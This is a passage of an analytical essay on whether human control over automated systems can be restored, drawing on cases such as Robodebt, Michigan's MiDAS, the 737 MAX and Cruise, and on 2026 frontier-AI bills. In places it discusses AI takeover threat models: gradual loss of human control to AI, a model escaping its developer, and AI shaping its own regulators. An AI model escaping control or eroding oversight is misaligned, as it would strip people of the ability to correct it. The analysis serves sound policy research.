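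| Regulation AT | Flash crash, five years before the proposal | None; withdrawn in 2020 | CFTC had the power but did not use it | Firms' existing controls | None beyond general principles | – |
| 737 MAX controls | 346 deaths | 4½ months | Aviation regulators, by grounding the aircraft | Flying by hand | Pilots can overcome MCAS | Yes, since 2020 |
| Boeing's design approvals | The same crashes | 26 months | US Congress, by statute | FAA engineers, in limited numbers | The FAA checks critical assumptions itself | Mostly, though Congress relaxed the alerting rule |
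| Robodebt | False debts for about 433,000 people | 5 years | Recipients, through the Federal Court | Payslips and compliance officers | Real evidence before a debt | Yes for averaging, but no general right to human review |
| Dutch childcare benefits | Ruinous repayments | 2½ years | Council of State, then parliament | Caseworkers already in place | Discretion to reduce a repayment | Yes, so far |
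| SyRI | Secret profiling | About 2 years from the lawsuit | Hague court, under human rights law | Ordinary inspections | None, but the system stopped | Partly; a 2025 law allows other data linking |
| Cruise | A car dragged a pedestrian | About 10 weeks | California DMV, by suspending permits | Human drivers | A safety driver | Yes, until the business closed |
| Waymo on freeways | Cars entered work zones | 6 months | California DMV, by restricting operations | City streets, or human drivers | None in the car; officials decide where it may go | In force since November 2026 |
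| Australian aged care tool | Too little support for some people | None after 13 months | Ombudsman, who can only recommend | Trained assessors | None yet | – |

### Power and a fallback

In all nine successful interventions, someone had a legal power the operator couldn't ignore. This is partly true by definition, since a reinstatement is an order, so the failures are more informative. Australia's aged care assessors could take over some decisions now, but the Ombudsman can't order the department to let them, and the Senate can't change the law alone.

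Robodebt is the closest case to a controlled comparison. The scheme used the same calculation in 2017 and 2019, but in 2017 nobody who wanted to stop it had the power to do so. The main difference by 2019 was that two recipients had gone to a court that could rule on the method itself.

Authorities had to be willing to use their power. The CFTC was reluctant to do so with Regulation AT, as were Australian ministers with Robodebt. The FAA was also slower than other regulators to ground the Boeing 737 MAX. Authorities are probably quicker to stop a system if they didn't approve it and don't benefit from it.

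All nine successes also had a fallback, though its quality varied. Trading could pause for five minutes, while the FAA had too few engineers to take back all the work it had delegated to Boeing. Both failures had a fallback too, so having one isn't enough to restore control. Because all eleven cases had a fallback, they can't show whether an authority could restore control without one, which is the situation the threshold version of the irreversibility premise is about.

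### What made some interventions faster

Visible harm mainly made regulators act faster. The Cruise collision and the flash crash each led to action within about five weeks. But a disaster was not necessary. The SEC proposed its ban on naked access before the flash crash, and the Hague court ruled against SyRI without evidence that anyone had lost money.

The benefits cases took years. A plane crash happens all at once and in public, while false debts arrive in separate letters, and each recipient may assume the mistake is their own. The government also ran the benefits systems itself, so no outside regulator could withdraw a permit, as one could in the faster cases. Either difference could explain the delay, and we can't separate their effects using these cases alone.

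The ability to complain or sue mattered most where no regulator had its own powers to intervene. Lawsuits ended income averaging in Australia and SyRI in the Netherlands, and the Council of State changed its reading of Dutch benefits law in a case about a parent's repayment. Lawsuits had little to do with the trading pauses, the grounding of the MAX or the Cruise suspension. Courts seem to be a slower substitute for a regulator with such powers, and they depend on somebody being willing to sue.

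Independent expertise mattered more for repairing a system than for stopping it. Judges in The Hague ruled against SyRI without seeing its risk model, and California officials didn't need a detailed understanding of Cruise's software to suspend its permits. But the FAA needed a long technical review before it let the MAX fly again. A regulator without such expertise can switch a system off, but must then either keep it off or trust the operator's repair, which can fail, as Waymo's did.

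### Does the rule have to bind every competitor?

A common rule wasn't necessary for reinstatement, although the displacement argument suggests it should matter more than anything else on the list. Regulators imposed checks on Boeing and Cruise that didn't apply to their main rivals.

Applying a rule to every competitor may matter more for whether human control lasts once it is restored. Cruise lost ground to Waymo while it had to use drivers, whereas no broker lost customers to a rival that had kept naked access. But the trading rules are also cheap to follow, and drivers are expensive. The limits on MCAS bind only Boeing, cost little now that the software exists, and have lasted, so a low cost may be enough. These cases can't separate the two explanations, because none of the regulators has tried a check that is expensive and binds everybody, such as a safety driver in every robotaxi.

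### What research on disasters adds

In *Lessons of Disaster*, Birkland studied terrorism, earthquakes and hurricanes, among other cases. He identified several conditions for reform after a disaster, including media attention, public concern, advocacy groups and existing policy ideas.

The six conditions do not include having a remedy ready before the failure, but this factor fits the faster cases well. The CME already had its five-second pause in 2010, and California's permits already included a stage with a safety driver. An authority that already has a remedy can act while the operator is still in a weak position to argue.

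The broadest test found no link between disasters and reform. *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change* (Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2021) studied 85 countries that had rated their own progress on 22 ways of reducing disaster risk, on a scale from 1 to 5. Between 2007–2011 and 2011–2015, average ratings did not rise more in countries that had suffered unusually frequent or severe disasters in the first period. The relationship was very weak and slightly negative. Chile and Japan both had economic losses far above their 30-year averages, but Chile reported an improvement of 0.85 points, while Japan, which had suffered the 2011 tsunami and the Fukushima nuclear accident, reported none.

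This is a useful warning against assuming that a bad enough accident will force a government to act, but it may not carry over well to automated systems. The governments rated themselves, and a broad national score can miss a specific new rule. More importantly, an earthquake has no operator to regulate, but when a single company's machine has caused the harm, an authority has an obvious target and often an obvious remedy, such as suspending the company's permit.

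*Recalibrating risk* (Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues, 2017) covers events more like the ones in the table: oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crashes. Balleisen and colleagues mostly study how regulation changes after a crisis rather than whether it does, and they deliberately chose cases in which some change typically followed. They also mention crises that arguably changed little, such as Hurricane Katrina, and a reform that no crisis preceded, the 1990 US acid rain programme.

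A new rule may also achieve little. *Policymaking in times of crisis* (Baumgartner and Chaqués Bonafont, 2025) introduces 14 studies and concludes that lasting change depends on institutions, leaders and political incentives, and that governments sometimes respond only symbolically. The manual step that the Australian government added to Robodebt in 2017 is a good example of a symbolic response. Birkland (2009) asks whether policymakers learn the correct lessons from a disaster, since they may be under pressure to "do something" without knowing which action to take.

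In *Unpacking the multidimensional relationship between crisis and policy change*, Capano, Mastroianni and Profeti (2026) selected 428 articles on the subject for full coding. They argue that researchers lack a strong theory of how crises cause change and so tend to explain each case after the event. The six conditions face the same objection, because conditions that fit are easy to find once the outcomes are known, though testing them on another case helps a little.

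### Michigan's fraud software

Michigan's unemployment agency was in serious financial trouble after the 2008 recession. In 2010 it owed the federal government $3.8 billion (Carr, 2024, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*). In October 2013 it introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which could decide by itself that somebody had committed fraud.

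Michigan Public's *Michigan's unemployment system is an automated mess* (2015) describes how MiDAS compared a worker's answers with the employer's and sent the worker a questionnaire if they differed. If it registered no reply within ten days, it recorded fraud. Some multiple-choice answers also led to a fraud finding, according to a federal appeals court opinion published by FindLaw. The finding became final unless the worker objected within 30 days.

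The person then had to repay the benefits plus a penalty of four times that amount, so someone who had received $10,000 owed $50,000 before interest. Kohl reports in *Automated Stategraft* that the agency's penalty and interest fund grew from $3 million to more than $69 million in about a year.

The 93% error rate that news reports and academic articles often give for MiDAS comes from the first batch of cases the state checked. Of the 53,633 cases the system had flagged, reviewers had checked 22,427 and found no fraud in 20,965, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017).

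The state finished a fuller review in August 2017, covering 62,784 fraud findings that nobody had appealed. According to the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), it reversed 85% of the 40,195 findings that the computer had made alone. It also reversed 44% of the 22,589 that had gone on to a human investigator. The overall rate was about 70%:

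(0.85 × 40,195 + 0.44 × 22,589) ÷ 62,784 ≈ 0.70

The agency was checking its own work, and it maintained that most of the people it cleared had been overpaid but had not intended fraud. In other cases it had made a mistake much like Robodebt's. Employers reported wages by the quarter, and the agency later found that people had not earned the money in the weeks they claimed benefits.

Investigators did better than the computer, although they may have received different kinds of cases. They still got 44% of their cases wrong, which is a reason for caution about human review.

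### How Michigan put staff back

The Sugar Law Center, a legal advocacy group, sued the agency in April 2015 over the lack of human oversight, Michigan Public (2015) reported. In August, 22 months after the launch, the agency stopped letting MiDAS decide fraud cases. The director testified that staff had warned her the system was finding fraud too often, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment*. But Kohl quotes the company that built MiDAS as saying that officials thought of turning the feature off only once it had become a big enough issue in the papers.

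Federal officials then made the change harder to reverse. In October 2015 the U.S. Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Program Letter No. 1-16* (2015) told every state that agency staff, not an automated system, must decide whether someone committed fraud, because the decision involves judging credibility and intent. States must follow such requirements to receive federal grants for running their programmes. Michigan's director had argued in September that she could find no such limit in the federal rules. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017) reports that the agency settled the Sugar Law Center's case in February 2017 and agreed to keep its new practice of having trained staff review all potential fraud cases.

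Compensation took much longer. The state was refunding $20.8 million by August 2017, but victims could not be sure they had the right to sue for further damages until the state's Supreme Court ruled in their favour in July 2022 (Michigan Public, 2022). In January 2024 a court approved a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people. Kohl wrote that year that the agency was still taking money from some people who had missed the 30-day deadline to object, even if the notice had gone to an old address.

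Michigan fits the earlier pattern fairly well. The harm was scattered across thousands of households, there was no independent permit to withdraw, and a lawsuit came before the change. Outside expertise also helped. In August 2015, Steve Gray, a law professor who helped unemployed workers, estimated that more than 90% of the people accused were innocent. He and a colleague had already sent a report to the Labor Department. The state's first review gave almost the same figure 16 months after his estimate.

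A credible threat may be enough, even without an order. Michigan's agency stopped before any court or regulator ordered it to, and the Australian government likewise gave up averaging before the Federal Court's orders. The fallback also doesn't have to be in good condition. Michigan had laid off many of its staff, according to Kohl, but still returned fraud decisions to people.

It is less clear how well the restored check works. In May 2016 a Sugar Law Center lawyer told Michigan Public (2016) that the state "continues to auto-adjudicate fraud cases". A later audit found that rules in MiDAS had helped close many of the 2.1 million fraud investigations the agency recorded between 2020 and 2022, Michigan Capitol Confidential reports. This doesn't prove a relapse, because an investigation can be closed without a finding of fraud. The U.S. Department of Labor still lists its 2015 letter as active,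 but Michigan now has to keep the staff check in place as it moves to new software, which was due to take over benefits in 2026.

### How often does control come back?

These cases can't show what regulators needed in order to succeed, since most were included because an authority intervened. Regulators succeeded in nine of the eleven, but if they had also tried and failed in another 90 cases that nobody wrote about, the true success rate would be about 9% and the table would look the same.

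Selection also makes the conditions look more important than they may be. Suppose 90% of all automated systems have a fallback and having one makes no difference to whether control returns. The chance that nine unrelated successes would all have a fallback is still 39%:

0.9⁹ ≈ 0.39

Only a comparison with failures can show that a condition matters, and two failures are far too few.

A better sample would start from the automation instead of the rescue. Nohrstedt and colleagues chose countries that had experienced disasters, whether or not they reformed afterwards. In the same way, researchers could list all the systems that removed or weakened a human check in certain industries and public services over, say, ten years, and draw cases at random before finding out what happened to them. For each system they would need to record:

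- how strong the competition was, what the human check cost, and which of the six conditions held before anyone intervened
- whether the system caused serious harm, and whether anybody noticed
- whether an authority tried to restore a check
- whether the check gave people effective control, and whether it still did five and ten years later

The second and third items matter because control can fail to return at several points. If people notice half of all harmful systems, authorities try to act on half of those, and half of the attempts succeed, then regulators succeed in 50% of their attempts but restore control over only one harmful system in eight.

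Making the list would be difficult. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from automated systems, includes MiDAS because of news coverage such as The Guardian's *Michigan unemployment agency made 20,000 false fraud accusations* (2016). A collection like this will leave out systems whose failures get no coverage, and people are probably least likely to regain control of those systems. Official registers would be better if they were complete, but in 2024 agencies had left most of their AI systems out of the Dutch register. Purchasing records and permit applications are probably more reliable, because agencies and companies create them before anyone knows how well a system will work.

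US unemployment agencies would be a practical place to start. Kohl writes that most states have bought systems that flag claims in a similar way, and all of them have been under the same federal rule since 2015. Researchers could measure how often staff reject the software's flags, and compare states that were sued with states that weren't, or states that kept their investigators with states that laid them off. But states don't lose claimants to each other, so a study of competition would also need industries such as share trading and robotaxis, where a firm that keeps people in the process can lose business to one that doesn't.

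## Do these cases show that lost control can be regained?

The eleven cases are evidence about the irreversibility premise, although they can't show how often people regain control. The premise is about control that people gave up to keep pace with rivals, so the strength of the evidence depends on how much competition people faced in each case.

### How much did competition matter?

| System | What weakened human control | Role of competition |
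|---|---|---|
| Naked access | Unfiltered orders could reach an exchange before a rival's | Strong |
| Share trading before the flash crash | Traders could leave an exchange that slowed down | Strong |
| 737 MAX | Airbus was selling the A320neo, and airlines wanted to avoid simulator training | Strong |
| Driverless cars | A driver's wages raise the cost of every ride | Strong |
| Robodebt, Dutch childcare benefits, MiDAS | Governments wanted to save money and catch fraud | Very weak |

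The welfare cases provide much less evidence about rivalry than the others. When Australia stopped averaging people's income under Robodebt, it gave up money it had hoped to collect, but no other agency took its place. These cases still bear on the wider argument, because Kulveit and colleagues expect states to automate for two reasons besides competition with other states: machines are cheaper administrators, and they don't challenge orders out of personal conviction. The cost motive fits Robodebt well.

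Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefits system took longer to fix than any of the competitive systems that regulators corrected, so weak competition doesn't make control easy to regain.

The claim that people never regain control looks false. Among the competitive cases, only driverless cars involved people losing a job to software and then getting it back, when Cruise and Pony.ai had to put people behind the wheel again. Someone who watches a reliable machine all day arguably has little effective control over it, but the MAX's pilots regained effective control that competition had helped to weaken.

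### How a common rule ends a race

A rule that requires every competitor to keep a human check removes the competitive advantage of dropping it. The check still costs money, and the industry as a whole may want the rule repealed. But a firm that wants to drop the check must now break the law or persuade the regulator to lift the rule for everyone, which is harder to do quietly.

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that industries have often raced to cut safety and that regulators know how to end such races. Their examples include American garment factories, meatpacking plants, steamboats and mines. Companies could neglect safety because other people bore much of the harm and customers couldn't easily judge a product's safety. Inspections, liability and labelling can change this by making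 companies pay for the harm they cause or giving buyers better information.

The trading rules fit this account, since exchanges and brokers had been competing on speed but accepted rules that slowed everyone slightly.

Narayanan and Kapoor also define control broadly. They think having a person approve every action usually fails, because either the person starts approving actions without checking them or a less careful competitor wins. They prefer audits, monitoring that calls in a person when something looks wrong, and systems that stop safely when they malfunction. By this standard, a five-minute trading pause is a good form of control even though no person decides to start it.

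Driverless cars are their main modern example. They believe Cruise fell behind Waymo in large part because it lost its permits, and that poor safety also contributed to the failure of Uber's self-driving business. They are probably right about the role of safety, but Waymo's taxis have no human drivers either. The regulator rewarded the company whose cars were safer, which is good for pedestrians but doesn't bring back human drivers. If machines become safer than people at more and more tasks, a regulator that mainly wants to prevent accidents will have less reason to require a person.

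Critics of the premise can reply that most people don't care who steers a taxi as long as officials they elect can decide where taxis may go. California's officials have kept that power. The disagreement is then about whether people will keep control of the regulator.

The common-rule argument is also weaker against the version of the premise in which restored checks don't last. Kulveit and colleagues cite work by Allan Dafoe, who argues that economic and military competition limits what can happen in the long run, even if everyone is free to make uncompetitive choices for a while. A few rules that cost little to follow have survived for 15 years, but that is compatible with Dafoe's argument.

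### Were these the easy cases?

Defenders of the premise can point out that regulators succeeded against systems that did one job each and usually had an identifiable operator. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves offer a counterexample in the algorithms that social media companies use to choose what people see. TikTok's success pushed its competitors to rely on these algorithms more. Critics blame them for many social problems, but regulators have been slow to act. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, one reason is that social harms are hard to trace to a particular product, whereas a car crash usually has a fairly clear cause. Another is that societies have had more than a century to develop standards for transport.

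They expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media. This is a large concession, because a gradual loss of human influence over the economy would look much more like social media than like a plane crash.

People also staffed the institutions that responded. FAA engineers reviewed MCAS, judges ruled against SyRI, and journalists and lawyers found the victims of false debts. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to take over parts of this work too, including drafting and interpreting laws. If officials need a second AI to understand the first one's decision, their review may add very little human judgment.

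Using the state to correct the economy could also move the problem from the economy to the state. Suppose AI takes most jobs and the government supports people from taxes on AI companies. People would then depend more on the state, while the state would depend less on them for taxes. Kulveit and colleagues call this a shifted burden. Nothing similar happened after the flash crash, because regulating stock exchanges didn't make the SEC a threat to anyone.

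A third point in the premise's defence is that most of the automation stayed. MCAS still moves the stabiliser, algorithms still trade shares, and Waymo's cars still drive themselves around San Francisco. But this supports the premise less than it seems to because, as Sienicki and Sienicki observe, people can delegate a great deal and still keep the right to decide, the option of replacing the system, and institutions that can change the arrangement. Pilots, for example, can be in charge of a Boeing aircraft that still has MCAS.

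These were easy cases, as the defenders say, but that doesn't show that difficult cases are hopeless. A society that has practised on easy cases may be better prepared for harder ones. California, for example, suspended one company's driverless permits before it wrote rules that let it restrict another's more precisely.

### Rivals beyond the regulator's reach

A common rule works only on firms that the regulator has power over. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that if a technology speeds up growth but is dangerous, the countries most willing to take shortcuts on safety could get ahead.

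Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a country which regulates AI badly will suffer most of the accidents itself. They note that states raced to build nuclear weapons but did not race to build nuclear power stations, because an unsafe station would harm the people living near it. Many countries restricted nuclear power heavily without waiting for their rivals to do the same.

This argument is good when applied to hospitals, banks and taxis. It doesn't cover armed forces, which Narayanan and Kapoor deliberately leave out of their essay, and the premise is most plausible in military competition. They also admit that a government might accept accidents at home to help its AI industry win abroad, although they saw no sign of this in 2025.

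Europe could ban the 737 MAX without waiting for the FAA because airlines need permission to fly in European airspace. Countries can't block a rival's weapons in the same way, since an army doesn't need the other side's permission to use them.

Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that states could agree to stop developing dangerous AI, because armed forces want those capabilities and no state could verify that the others had stopped. They propose deterrence instead. If one state tried to dominate the rest through AI, its rivals would threaten to sabotage the project, first by hacking and in the extreme case by attacking data centres. This might restrain a race without a common regulator, but it would not help citizens oversee the AI their own government uses, and a misjudged attack could start a war.

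None of the eleven cases bears on this directly, because no state had to give up a military advantage.

### What would make restoration fail?

Regulators in these cases could act because somebody noticed the harm. The EU's AI Act tries to make this more likely by requiring providers of the most capable general-purpose models to keep track of serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* points out that this duty depends entirely on what counts as a "serious incident". A model escaping its developer's control probably should count, but a slow fall in the number of company decisions that people make probably wouldn't, since there is no single event to report. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring such trends directly, for example by tracking AI's share of the economy and the fraction of major corporate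 decisions that AI systems make.

A regulator could also come to depend on the systems it regulates. The FAA relied on Boeing's flight data, but it had its own engineers and test pilots. If a regulator and the companies it oversees all used the same AI model, one fault could both cause an accident and hide the cause from investigators. The regulator would reduce this risk by using a different, simpler system for oversight and by keeping some staff who can work without either system.

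Some AI systems may have no operator for a regulator to stop. Waymo can update every car in its fleet, but a company that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, can't take them back because other people can copy the model and run it on their own computers. A regulator could still restrict particular uses of the model, such as deciding on loans, but suspending the developer's permit would achieve little.

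The last two dangers, that no fallback remains and that stopping costs more than continuing, are closely connected.

### An illustration of growing dependence

In this invented example, a country moves goods worth €1,000 million a month, and software plans a growing share of the deliveries. A fault then ruins 10% of the deliveries the software plans, and engineers need a month to repair it. The authorities can leave the software running or switch it off. If they switch it off, human planners take over as many of its deliveries as they can, and the country loses the value of the rest.

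Cost of stopping = €1,000m × software's share × fraction people can't take over

Harm avoided = €1,000m × software's share × 10%

| Software's share | People can take over | Cost of stopping | Harm avoided | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100% | €0 | €20m | Stop |
| 50% | 95% | €25m | €50m | Stop |
| 70% | 85% | €105m | €70m | Keep running |
| 90% | 40% | €540m | €90m | Keep running |

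The software's share appears in both formulas, so it doesn't affect which choice is cheaper. That depends on whether people can take over more than 90% of the software's work. A country that kept enough trained planners could switch the software off even after using it for nearly everything, while one that let them all go could be unable to switch it off even at a much lower share.

The authorities have other choices. They could train planners while the faulty software keeps running. Suppose that in the last row €300 million of training raised the fraction people can take over to 95%. Stopping would then cost €45 million a month and avoid €90 million of harm, so the training would pay for itself if the fault lasted about another seven months:

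€300m ÷ (€90m − €45m) ≈ 6.7

Training wouldn't be worth the money for a fault that engineers can fix in a month. In this way, a series of sensible decisions can eliminate a fallback. If the fault affected only certain routes, the authorities could also switch the software off only on those routes, much as California has kept Waymo off freeways.

The arithmetic shows how people could get stuck, but anyone who claims that the loss of control is permanent must also explain why nobody would ever pay for the training. In Sahoo's model, nobody pays because the money would earn more elsewhere. This is convincing for a company, but a government may pay for something that loses money in most years, as many do with emergency oil stocks. Hendrycks and colleagues give a better reason. People may eventually lose the skills, and then there would be no one left to teach them.

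The threshold version of the premise therefore survives these cases, all of which had a fallback.

### Can institutions adapt in time?

Narayanan and Kapoor's confidence rests largely on their argument that organisations take decades to reorganise their work around a new technology, which gives regulators time to respond. They acknowledge that the main danger to their position is that people could adopt AI too quickly for regulators to intervene in time. In April 2025 they had seen no rapid adoption of AI for consequential tasks, but that observation is now more than a year and a half old.

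Sienicki and Sienicki compare the time between important changes in the AI systems people use with the time it takes to assess a change and respond. If a new model arrives every three months and a regulator needs five months to act, each decision may concern a model that companies have already replaced. They add that this mismatch isn't necessarily dangerous, because an existing rule may cover the new model, or the regulator may be able to delay its release.

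Organisations' slowness to adopt AI helps regulators less than it first appears, because regulators are slow to act too. Robodebt lasted about five years after the first legal warnings. A response that took five years would be quick enough if AI took 30 years to spread through government, but far too slow if it took three.

In a later essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan oppose strict government limits on which models companies may release. They expect adversaries to match the best models within months, so limits would delay them only briefly, and governments would need ever wider controls over research and publishing to keep the limits effective. They would rather invest in resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it, through measures that help no matter who built the AI. Examples include finding security flaws in hospitals'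 software before attackers do and screening orders for synthetic biology materials.

But resilience needs many public bodies to pass laws, spend money and share information, and Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the US federal government is not good at this. They blame procedures and opportunities to block decisions that have accumulated over decades. Their remedy for AI risk therefore depends on solving a problem that has long been hard to fix.

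Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, take this problem more seriously. They call advanced AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but think human and organisational change will set the pace of its effects. They see institutions as a source of stability, but believe that adapting to AI will require "dramatic institutional change". In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that staying in control of AI would not require drastic policy interventions. The two positions are compatible, since one concerns rules for AI and the other the institutions around it. But in the newer essay, a good outcome depends on reforms that governments have mostly not begun.

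Kapoor and colleagues also criticise people who treat existing institutions as fixed, and cite resistance to driverless cars as an example of how this can block progress. Their example is a useful reminder that restoring a human check is not always an improvement. If Waymo's safety figures are right, a rule that sent its passengers back to ordinary taxis would lead to more injuries.

### Powers over frontier models in December 2026

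The most capable AI models, known as frontier models, are harder to regulate than a taxi fleet, and governments are only starting to acquire legal powers over them. The EU has gone furthest. On 2 August 2026, according to The Next Web, the European Commission gained the power to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The power to restrict market access resembles Europe's power to keep the 737 MAX out of its airspace, but an AI company shut out of Europe can still use its model and sell it elsewhere.

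The United States relies mainly on agreements with companies. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that leading developers signed voluntary commitments with the White House in September 2026, and that the White House's AI task force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. About two weeks before the signing, ARI (2026), an advocacy group, and other organisations warned the Senate that AI companies' earlier voluntary commitments went only as far as the companies allowed. They asked for government standards and mandatory independent audits.

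Congress is considering three bills that would go further. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

| Bill | Who would test models | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Developers need approval before they release an advanced model |
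| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government staff inside the companies | Sets safety standards and covers models that companies use only internally |

The MONITOR Act would require approval in advance. Hashim and colleagues write that this would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach, so the government may already have more informal influence than the word "voluntary" suggests. But a later administration could drop an informal arrangement more easily than a legal requirement.

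The SAFE AI Act comes closest to reinstating human control. It would let the government require developers to keep "specified levels of meaningful human oversight" and to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect allow a ban on fully automated AI research. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most other measures would not apply for 18 months.

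None of these bills has become law, and only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican backer. Earlier proposals had poor prospects too. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, reported in September that senators expected no progress on the kill switch bill or two others, one of which would have banned superintelligence.

AI companies are also trying to shape the rules. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) criticises a leaked draft that Anthropic had circulated to lawmakers. Hashim considers the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argues that it might make blocking a dangerous model legally harder than it is now. Kulveit and colleagues expect this kind of influence to grow as AI companies get richer. Such influence has not yet kept stronger proposals out of Congress, where the MONITOR Act and the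 draft SAFE AI Act appeared about seven weeks after the leak.
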